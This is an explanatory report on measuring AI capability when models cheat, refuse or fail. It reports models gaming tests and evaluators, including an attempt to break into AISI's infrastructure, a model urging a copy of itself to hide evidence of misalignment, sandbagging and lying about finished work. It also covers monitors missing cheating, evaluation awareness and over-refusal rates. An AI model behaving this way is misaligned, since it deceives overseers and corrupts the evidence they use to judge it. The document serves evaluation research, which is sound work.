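The two curves agree on one-hour tasks and differ by 28 points on eight-hour tasks, but their 50% horizons differ by a factor of 25. The steep curve crosses 50% at a length where METR has tasks. The shallow curve is still at 80% for a 30-hour task, and METR had no longer tasks, so its 280-hour horizon is an extrapolation to tasks about nine times as long as any in the suite.

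Extrapolating that far makes the horizon sensitive to tiny differences. If *b* falls from 0.43 to 0.40, success on eight-hour tasks rises by less than one percentage point, but the horizon rises from about 280 hours to 430. On the steep curve, one extra percentage point at eight hours adds less than half an hour to the horizon.

The suite also has few long tasks. According to METR, only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five take 16 hours or more. At METR's usual six runs per task, those five tasks provide 30 runs, so a change in how ten of those runs are scored moves the success rate by 33 percentage points. METR treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

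Even the task lengths are uncertain. METR timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. According to METR's analysis, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Errors of this size probably lead METR to overestimate the lengths of the longest tasks, and therefore the time horizons of the strongest models.

Cheating makes this worse if it happens mostly on long, hard tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that pattern in a test of coding models on difficult, unseen problems. The test did not include OpenAI's GPT models, but METR's results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly, because discarding its cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. The choice of counting rule therefore affected the runs that determine where the curve crosses 50%.

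The shape of the curve also affects the horizon. The curve has to fit the easy tasks too, so a few careless failures on them make it shallower and can push the horizon up. In March 2026, METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

METR also found that a version with the same slope for every model predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard curve did. A shared slope would probably have made the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol less extreme. In the invented example, holding *b* at 1 and raising the whole curve until success on eight-hour tasks reaches 90% gives a horizon of about 37 hours instead of 280. That is still more than three times the original 11 hours, so a better curve would only partly solve the problem.

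The measurements were imprecise before cheating became a serious problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *How to game the METR plot* criticises the original suite for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. It also suggests that the logistic curve may have produced the exponential trend. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, showed that a very different curve also gives an exponential trend. That is a good defence of the trend across many models, but a single model's estimate can still depend heavily on the curve.

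METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), extends the suite. It includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take humans far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should reduce the extrapolation, and the open-ended ones may be harder to cheat on, since people score some of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful.

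### How often models cheat

In July 2026, AISI published cheating rates for five models on its capture-the-flag tasks. AISI did not prompt any of them to cheat, but all five tried. The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Model | Runs with at least one cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
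| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, GPT-5.4's rate would have a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 17%, which includes the rates of both other OpenAI models, so the order of these three may be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real if AISI ran each model about the same number of times.

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for leaks. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating rate, and thinks training methods matter more. A comparison cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) fits that view. On a test of reward hacking with tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version tuned with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. *Coding or Cheating?* also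 interprets the behaviour as a habit learned in training environments that leaked their answers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers a single model family and *Coding or Cheating?* infers the cause from the behaviour.

AISI's most striking case came from a misconfigured task that had no honest solution. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing code and running it on an outside service on the open internet. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. A scorer that recorded only passes and failures would have marked this run as an ordinary failure.

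CAISI's rates are much lower, mainly because they count only runs in which cheating led to a pass. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old transcripts for such runs.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code for specific tests | 0.2% |
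| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Causing the effect without the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

AISI's 8–14% counts runs in which a model tried to cheat, whether or not the cheating worked. Models can try to cheat far more often than they succeed. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the test files, which had no effect because the scorer restores the originals before marking.

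The rates also depend on which runs an evaluator pools. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 2,490 runs. Five of those runs, all by OpenAI's o4-mini, account for the 0.2% in the table, so that model's rate was 1.0% and the other four models' rate was zero. The 4.8% for CVE-Bench may reflect the tasks more than the models, because it covers only 15 tasks and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them.

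Evaluators also choose whether to divide by all runs or only by successful ones. CAISI found four Cybench runs that passed by cheating, or 0.3% of all transcripts, which implies a total of about 1,300. A 2026 audit found reward hacking in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs, about eleven times CAISI's figure, but the two rates have different denominators. If 30% of CAISI's runs succeeded, its four cases would be 1.0% of the successes, and the audit's rate would be only about three times as high. If only 9% succeeded, the two rates would be about equal. Any remaining gap could come from different models, different internet access or a better search for cheating.

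Reporting reward hacking as a share of successful runs is better for judging a published score, because it gives the proportion of passes the model got by cheating, while a share of all runs better describes how the model behaves. Evaluators can support both uses by publishing the numbers of attempted cheats, successful cheats, passes and total runs.

### Finding cheating in transcripts

At six runs per task, GPT-5.6 Sol's evaluation would have needed about 1,370 runs, and a single transcript can be very long, so evaluators have language models read the transcripts first. CAISI gives its reviewer models the transcript, its score, the intended solution, and a list of known shortcuts for the benchmark with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Three models read each transcript and rate from 1 to 10 how confident they are that it shows each kind of cheating. CAISI reported cases with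 an average confidence of at least 5.

CAISI deliberately had its reviewers mark too many runs as suspect at first, such as any with an internet search or a success that differed from the known solution. People then checked the marked runs and refined the instructions. Giving reviewers the intended solution helped a lot, because challenge designers hide flags in so many places that reviewers had mistaken legitimate solutions for cheating. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that AISI has since built free software for this work, Inspect Scout, with the company Meridian Labs.

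METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review each flagged run before METR changes the run's score. A full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, in part because of this work.

Human checks are essential when cheating is rare. Suppose 4 of 1,300 runs involve successful cheating, and a monitor catches all four but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs. It would flag 17 runs, 13 of them honest, and the apparent cheating rate would be 1.3% instead of 0.3%.

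Having people check only the flagged runs removes false alarms but does not recover the cheating that the monitor missed, which is why CAISI and AISI describe their rates as lower bounds. Averaging reviewers' scores can also hide a correct detection. If one of CAISI's reviewers is certain of cheating and gives a 10 while the other two give a 2, the average is 4.7 and the case goes unreported. AISI's label is slightly less reliable than CAISI's. CAISI had people confirm every successful case, whereas AISI adjusted its monitor to reduce false alarms but does not report that people confirmed every flagged attempt. Any remaining false alarms would raise AISI's rates.

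Some evaluators rate reward hacking on a scale instead of recording a yes or no. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on 20 very long coding tasks and had a language model give each of 1,300 runs a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means honest work, and a score of about 0.3 means the first suspicious act, such as probing the scorer or reading a solution file. A score of 0.85 or higher means the submitted work contains a deliberate workaround for the scorer. Reporting the number of runs at each level lets readers separate attempts from successes and choose their own threshold.

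Asking the model whether it cheated would take much less work, but AISI found the answers unreliable. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they admitted the action but said it was permitted, which may have been a misunderstanding.

A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reveal cheating. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because the amount it writes varies with each action. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning showed no sign of an unauthorised action. Models sometimes broke the rules even when their reasoning had addressed them. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included doubts about whether a particular action was allowed, and the model then took a different prohibited action.

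AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. The review gives useful assurance about the kinds of cheating that reviewers can recognise but, as AISI acknowledges, it can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

Newer models appear to cheat less. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a benchmark of 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time. Models from several other companies had rates above 10%. These figures are not comparable with AISI's because the scenarios differ.

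A falling rate of detected cheating could mean either that models cheat less or that they hide it better. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

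### Choosing a counting rule

When cheating is rare, the rule for scoring it hardly affects an average success rate. If 0.3% of runs pass by cheating, counting them as failures instead of successes lowers the score by 0.3 percentage points. The rule matters when cheating is common, or when the result depends on a few hard tasks, as a time horizon does.

The best argument for counting cheating as failure is that the model did not show the skill the test was meant to measure. A model also shouldn't score higher because it more readily ignores the rules. The argument is stronger when the instructions state the penalty, as CAISI's now do, because the model then had a reason to try to solve the task honestly. But counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, which is risky in a safety evaluation. The 11.3-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is too low if the model could have honestly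 solved some of the tasks it cheated on.

Counting every cheat as a success gives a rough upper limit, though few people would defend the practice. It is most reasonable when the shortcut would also work outside the test. Someone who wants to take an unprotected server offline doesn't care whether the attack uses the intended vulnerability, so GPT-4o's flood of random data shows a real, if crude, ability to do harm. By contrast, extracting answers from hidden tests would not work in an ordinary software project, which has no such tests. A run that does this shows some skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses, but not that the model could have written the software.

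Discarding the runs treats their results as missing. CAISI suggests this when violations are rare, and recommends automatically scoring the runs as failures when violations are common and affect many tasks. This division makes sense because a few missing runs do little harm. For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, the discarded runs included all the evidence from several long tasks, and the upper limit of the interval rose from 40 hours to 11,400 hours.

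Closing the loophole and running the task again is better than any of the three options, because it shows whether the model can solve the task honestly. *EvalSafetyGap* asks evaluators to report whether the behaviour persists after such a fix. It may often persist. In *Coding or Cheating?*, nearly every model still looked for the answer even though the environment had already been hardened against leaks. Some searched the project's history, then recovered deleted objects from its storage, and then searched the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Repeated fixes also take time that an evaluator may not have before a model's release.

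If the evaluator can't rerun the tasks, it should publish the result under all three rules, as METR did, and state which one it would normally use. It should also report the number of cheating runs at each task length, because ten cheating runs on the five longest tasks could change a time horizon by hundreds of hours, while ten spread across one-hour tasks would barely change it.

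## Refusals and safeguards

A refusal can hide a skill that a model has. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a serious case when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each run ten times on each of 71 hacking challenges. About 30% of the runs by one anonymised model, B4, lasted roughly 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in those runs were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 mostly entered these refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 runs, so the scorer counted them as wrong answers. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had never attempted.

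### What counts as a refusal

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tests how models respond to biological research requests. It separates "should not" refusals, which apply a policy, from "cannot" refusals, which report a limit of capability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines refusals as the result of safeguards, so it counts only "should not" refusals.

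The wording of an answer often doesn't show whether a model refused or lacked the skill. AISI found three models that worked on a task for a while and then stopped, claiming that it was impossible or asking the user for help. It calls these "eventual soft refusals", but a model that couldn't finish the task would produce the same messages. RefusalBench's design suggests a check. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, and each set asks for the same protein-design work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and one from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. If a model completes the first and declines the third, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

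The refusal may also come from outside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes training that teaches the model to decline, classifiers that monitor its internal activity and can stop an answer midway, and scans that block unsafe outputs. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that classifiers screened each prompt before it reached Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and kept flagged prompts from the model. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests that the refusals came from a few standard templates. They therefore attribute the refusals to the route through which they accessed the models rather than to the models' weights, so the same weights could produce far fewer refusals through another route.

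The timing of a refusal can help identify its source. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* covers 10,552 attempts at biology tasks. Most refusals on the biosecurity benchmarks came almost instantly, which suggests that a filter had blocked the prompt.

Some blocks could leave no visible sign. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the models' system card, reports that Anthropic initially planned to alter some queries about frontier AI development, or steer the model's answers, without telling the user. An evaluator testing the model on such queries could have mistaken the weakened answers for its best work. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, after heavy criticism. According to Anthropic's revised system card, the replacement is a switch to an Opus model.

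Evaluators should report partial answers as a separate category, because papers differ on whether to count them as refusals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) both used GPT-4o-mini to label responses, but only the second counted a partial refusal as a refusal. The difference could matter a great deal on dangerous topics, because Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 frontier models they compared tended to hedge but help on the riskiest prompts.

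### The same refusal in two kinds of test

A refusal raises a model's score in an evaluation of safeguards, but in an evaluation of capability it lowers the score without showing what the model can do.

Anthropic's tests of whether a model can run an online influence campaign separate evidence about safeguards from evidence about capability. Anthropic reports that the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused, which is evidence about its safeguards. Only the result for a "helpful-only" version, trained without safeguards, is evidence about capability, and that version was well below the level needed to run a campaign alone. The helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Testing only a version that refused would not have revealed this possible problem. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because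 the test appeared saturated and used simulated people.

Even in a safeguard test, a higher refusal rate isn't always better. On RefusalBench, the refusal rates of 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on the same prompts. Weidener and colleagues also calculate Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of high-risk prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything has a J of zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than its predecessors', and it was no better at detecting high-risk prompts.

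J depends on the benchmark's labels, though. RefusalBench assigns risk by the target protein, not by what the answer would let someone do. One of its high-risk prompts is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. A high J shows that a model's refusals match the labels, but not necessarily that they prevent harm.

### Four ways to measure capability

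An evaluator who wants to measure capability has four main ways to deal with refusals.

| Method | What the score describes | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Test the public model and count refusals as failures | What users of the product get at that time | Understates what the underlying model can do |
| Exclude refused tasks | Performance on tasks the safeguards allow | The remaining tasks may be easier, harder or less dangerous |
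| Revise the prompts | Performance when the request is worded acceptably | Depends on the evaluator's effort, and may change the task |
| Test a version with reduced safeguards | Something close to the underlying capability | The version may differ from the released model in other ways |

Some evaluators of Anthropic's recent models instead used a fallback model, which takes over when a safeguard blocks the first model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores with two Opus models as fallbacks, as well as scores that count every task they assisted on as a failure. It also gives the number of assisted tasks, so readers can calculate a third score that excludes them.

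| Benchmark | With fallback | Refusals as failures | Refused tasks excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 60/262 (22.9%) | 28/262 (10.7%) | 28/67 (41.8%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 227/267 (85.0%) | 211/267 (79.0%) | 211/244 (86.5%) |

On SRE Bench, the highest score is almost four times the lowest. The lowest score measures Fable 5.1 alone with its safeguards on, and the highest counts only the quarter of tasks in which those safeguards did not intervene. The fallback score measures a service made up of several models.

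Counting refusals as failures can make a strong model look incompetent. When Vals AI ran the earlier Fable 5 with a fallback, the model scored 93.18% on the GPQA Diamond science questions and ranked second. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. The lower score is useful to a scientist choosing a product, but it's a poor measure of the model's scientific knowledge.

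Refusal measurements can become outdated because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. The harness can also change the refusal rate. On one biology benchmark, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. With Opus 5, Claude Code had the higher refusal rate on all the non-biosecurity benchmarks.

Evaluators who allow a fallback model have to check when it was used. Claude Code recorded Fable 5's switches to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so anyone who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Fallback rates also depend on the unit of measurement. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fallback on about 8% of tasks for Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, it reported that the fallback produced about 4% of output tokens. These figures don't show that refusals halved, because one long task can use as many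 tokens as dozens of short ones.

Excluding refused tasks from the score would be fair if refusals were random, but LatchBio found that they weren't. Fable 5.1 nearly always refused work on pathogens and never refused work on model organisms such as mice and zebrafish. On one therapeutics benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. From a perfect score on those seven, an evaluator could learn little about the model's ability in drug discovery and nothing about its ability on the tasks that most concern a safety evaluator.

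An evaluator can partly check for this bias by giving the same tasks to a model that doesn't refuse them. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and scored 22.8% on those it completed without a fallback. GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on those same tasks and 24.0% on the whole set, so the refused tasks were about as hard for GPT-5.5 as the others. This makes Fable 5's score more credible. On SRE Bench, the tasks that needed a fallback had a pass rate of only 16%, but the scores alone don't show whether this was because the tasks were harder or because the Opus models were weaker.

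The International Network accepts revising prompts to find the upper limit of a capability, provided that the evaluator documents the changes. How well this works depends on what causes the refusals. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a request, on 36 of their prompts. Refusal rates moved by no more than 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. Anthropic's stable rates are consistent with a filter that such instructions barely affect. An evaluator who keeps rewriting prompts until the refusals stop may also make the task easier.

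Testing a model with reduced safeguards gives the best evidence of what it could do if its safeguards failed. In a post on the capabilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Mythos 5 scored 84–93% on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked the tasks. Both share the same underlying model, but a test that counted refusals as failures would have scored Fable 5 at or near zero.

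"Reduced safeguards" can mean several things, however. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1 and in another as having none. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so it still refuses some requests. The helpful-only version is different again. In the comparison with Kimi K3, the British and American institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which would not by itself remove refusals the models had learned in training.

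A version without safeguards can also be less capable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's o1 scored better with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removed them also made the model less capable. The best approach is to test both versions and treat the higher score as a lower bound on capability.

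OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, but METR doesn't define "railfree" in its published account or state which version produced its three time-horizon estimates. Refusals may have been rare on METR's software tasks, but a reader can't tell whether they lowered the estimates, or whether the estimates describe the model that OpenAI released.

### What the standards ask for

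STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports, has the most detailed rule. At a minimum, the report must state which safeguards were active in each test and whether the testers tried to bypass them. If they tested misuse only on a version with reduced safeguards, the report must disclose that. For full credit, it must also describe how rigorous the bypass attempts were, or explain why nobody made any. Where refusals affected the results, it should disclose how much, for example with the number of items refused. A separate criterion requires evaluators to state which model version they used in each test.

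The International Network asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off and to explain how that choice fits the aim of the test. It also asks them to document any attempts to bypass the safeguards and the effects of those attempts. In its playbook, OpenAI asks whether refusals were part of the results and, if so, how many samples they compromised.

None of the three prescribes a counting rule, which is reasonable because the right rule depends on the claim. But without one, a reader who knows the number of refusals may still be unable to recalculate a score. On SRE Bench, the fallback score and the number of assisted tasks (195) were not enough to work out how many passes belonged to Fable 5.1. Vals AI made that calculation possible by also reporting the score with those tasks counted as failures.

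### Nine steps out of ten

Suppose a model completes nine steps of a ten-step task and declines the tenth. This is a refusal under the rule in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, but not under the rule in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, because the model did part of what the user asked.

If a model completes nine steps of a ten-step task and refuses the last, a pass-or-fail scorer would record the same failure as if it had refused at once. That score is right for someone who needs the finished product, since a refusal at any step can stop an automated research pipeline, as Weidener and colleagues point out. For a capability claim, scoring the attempt as a failure or excluding it discards evidence of nine successes. The evaluator should report that the model completed nine steps and that the tenth is untested.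 Running a version with reduced safeguards from the same point could then show whether the model can do the last step.

Whether a safeguard worked depends on which steps of a task are dangerous. A safeguard that stops an attacker at the tenth step has worked if only that step turns harmless parts into something harmful, but it came too late if the first nine already gave the attacker most of the help they needed. OpenAI designed GPT-5.6's safeguards as a series of barriers, so that an attacker who completes one step still faces others before causing severe harm. Evaluators testing such a design have to report how far each attempt got.

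Refusals often come partway through a task. Outside the biosecurity benchmarks, most of the refusals that LatchBio recorded came after Fable 5.1 had started work, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. If a fallback model then finishes the task, the pass can't be credited to either model alone. McCaslin and colleagues suggest counting refused items, but that count would not distinguish late refusals from immediate ones. Evaluators should therefore also record the step at which each attempt stopped and, where they can tell, whether the model or a filter stopped it.

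## Broken tasks and deliberate underperformance

When a model fails a task without refusing it, the evaluator still has to work out why. The task may have been broken, the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging), or the model may have been unable to do the task. A capability score is meant to capture only the last of these.

An evaluator can find a broken task by trying to solve it, without running the model. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to find because the task is sound and the model's wrong answers may look like ordinary errors. One method is to give the model a reason to do badly and check whether its score falls.

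### How a good solution can fail

OpenAI considers broken tasks common enough that evaluators should check for them routinely. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for doing so. The table combines the main faults from both sources.

| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | Labelling errors in BIRD, a test of database queries, distort its scores | Have experts verify the answers |
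| Unstated requirement | The scorer expects a reply that begins with "Answer:", but the task doesn't mention this | State the required format in the task |
| Missing file or wrong software version | The task needs a package that the test machine lacks | Run a known solution from start to finish |
| Unreliable service | A limit on requests to the websites in WebArena, a web-browsing test, kept agents from finishing tasks | Detect interruptions and stop the run |
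| Test that rejects valid solutions | The scorer accepts one final state of a database when several would satisfy the request | Include every acceptable final state |

Running a known solution is probably the most useful of these checks for the effort it takes. If it passes, the task is solvable and the scorer accepts at least one correct answer. The scorer may still reject other correct answers, so someone also has to read a sample of the failed attempts.

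Unreliable services can break a task on one day and not the next. If a service is down for 10% of attempts, a model that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time scores 72%, while another model tested the following week may be unaffected. Checking the benchmark only when it comes out won't catch this.

Evaluators can't rely on a model to report that a task is impossible. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The rate was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Impossible tasks can also provoke worse behaviour, as in the misconfigured task that led a model to attack AISI's infrastructure.

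### An audit of ten agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues started with 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won academic awards. They applied their checklist to ten of these that had open code, and ran experiments to confirm the faults and measure their effects. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, which requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Seven had problems with outcome validity, which requires that a pass always means the agent did the task. All ten had gaps in their reporting, including eight with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design.

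| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes every task that is meant to be impossible | 38% for doing nothing |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
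| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | 100% possible with no task solved |

Except for the OSWorld fault, which makes good work fail, these faults let bad work pass, so an evaluator who looks only for impossible tasks will miss much of the problem.

The τ-bench fault was large enough to change a ranking. The benchmark includes requests that an airline agent should turn down, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and on these the scorer passes any agent that leaves the booking database unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o, at 35%. A working agent's score is probably inflated by less than 38 points, since it may turn down some of these requests for the right reason. Running a do-nothing agent takes almost no effort, and a score well above zero suggests that the benchmark is faulty.

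The OSWorld figure looks like an upper limit. Thirteen of the 46 tasks (28%) were broken, so the agent lost 28 points only if it would otherwise have solved all 13.

The same checklist exposed two faults in CVE-Bench, the hacking benchmark in which GPT-4o flooded a server. For one type of attack, the scorer searched the database log for a delay command but didn't check that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. For another, agents could reach a supposedly restricted server through a shortcut in the test network. The team found the shortcut because agents passed that part in every trial run, which seemed suspicious.

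These results don't show how common faulty tasks are. Zhu and colleagues chose popular benchmarks that covered a range of skills, not a random sample, and a benchmark could fall short because of a few bad tasks. An evaluator has to audit individual tasks to find the share that are faulty, as OpenAI did with part of SWE-bench Verified.

### Removing tasks after the run

When an evaluator drops broken tasks and recalculates the score, the new score can be less accurate than the original if reviewers looked for faults only among the tasks the model failed.

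Suppose a model can solve 60% of tasks of a certain kind. A test has 80 sound tasks, 10 that mark every answer wrong and 10 that mark every answer right. The model passes 48 of the sound tasks and all 10 that accept any answer, so it scores 58%. Reviewers who read only the failed attempts find and remove the 10 impossible tasks, which raises the score to 58 out of 90, or 64%. If they had also removed the 10 tasks that accept any answer, the score would have been 48 out of 80, the correct 60%.

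Removing faulty tasks can bias a comparison between models, even if every task removed is faulty. Suppose models A and B each pass 50 of 100 tasks. Twenty of the tasks have an unstated requirement, which each model meets half the time by chance. Reviewers read only A's failures, find the 10 faulty tasks that A failed, and remove them for both models. B had passed about 5 of those 10. A now has 50 out of 90, or 56%, and B has 45 out of 90, or 50%. The models are equally good, but A appears to lead by 6 points. This mistake is easy to make when A is the new model and everyone is reading its transcripts.

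OpenAI audited only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently. The audit was enough to justify retiring the benchmark, but it would have been a poor basis for a corrected score.

Removing a task because no model has solved it is also risky. The task may just be hard, and removing it makes the test easier at the top end, where evaluators most need information. A failed reference solution, or a requirement that nobody could have inferred from the instructions, is much better evidence that the task is broken.

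Auditing the tasks before the run is safest. If a fault turns up later, reviewers should judge tasks without knowing which models passed them, look at successes as well as failures, and apply the same removals to every model. Repairing and rerunning a broken task is better than removing it, because the mix of tasks stays the same. Zhu and colleagues suggest sampling when a full audit costs too much. If reviewers check 50 randomly chosen tasks and find 5 broken, probably between 3% and 22% of the whole benchmark is broken.

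The International Network asks evaluators who refine their protocol between runs to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. When evaluators remove tasks, they should therefore report how many they removed, what was wrong with each, and the score before and after. They should also state whether the reviewers had seen the results and how many of the removed tasks each model had passed. In the example above, readers could spot the problem because the report would show that A had passed none of the removed tasks and B had passed 5.

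### Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5

A model might sandbag if a high score would interfere with one of its goals. Apollo Research creates this conflict on purpose. In its tests of GPT-5.5, the context indicated that high scores might block the model's deployment or trigger unlearning, which is training that removes a capability. Apollo also ran a control version without this incentive. If the model was sandbagging, it should have scored lower with the incentive than without it.

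GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of the tasks in this group. It scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test, with and without the incentive, and 99.6% on a third test that gave it a reason to score below 50%.

The model's written reasoning complicated the result. The 52% of samples mentioned earlier, in which the model showed signs of recognising an alignment test, came from the third test with the incentive. The rate in the control was 0%. In some of the 52%, the model explicitly called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval".

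The scores are good evidence that this incentive, presented in this way, did not make GPT-5.5 underperform. They mean more because Apollo Research has found sandbagging before. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes GPT-5 sandbagging to keep its capabilities from being removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its findings, also reports sandbagging by OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and by a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

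GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it had spotted the trap. According to the published figures, only 0.4% of its answers on the third test were wrong. Even if all the wrong answers came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model was still right in 99.2% of those samples. Awareness that appeared in the reasoning therefore can't explain the whole result, though awareness that didn't appear there still could.

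The 0% in the control suggests that the incentive itself revealed the test. A warning that high scores will lead to unlearning would be odd in an ordinary task. The two versions therefore differed both in the incentive and in how much they looked like a test, and the comparison can't separate the effects. A second control with an equally odd warning, that low scores will lead to unlearning, could help.

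The result also doesn't rule out sandbagging for other reasons or on other subjects. Apollo supplied the motive in the text, but a model that acquired one in training would be more worrying. The system card doesn't give the number of questions, so readers can't calculate how often the model might sandbag without the test detecting it.

### Awareness without underperformance

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested. It can occur without sandbagging, as in GPT-5.5, or with it, as in the early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who reports only evaluation awareness or only sandbagging leaves out information readers need to interpret the other.

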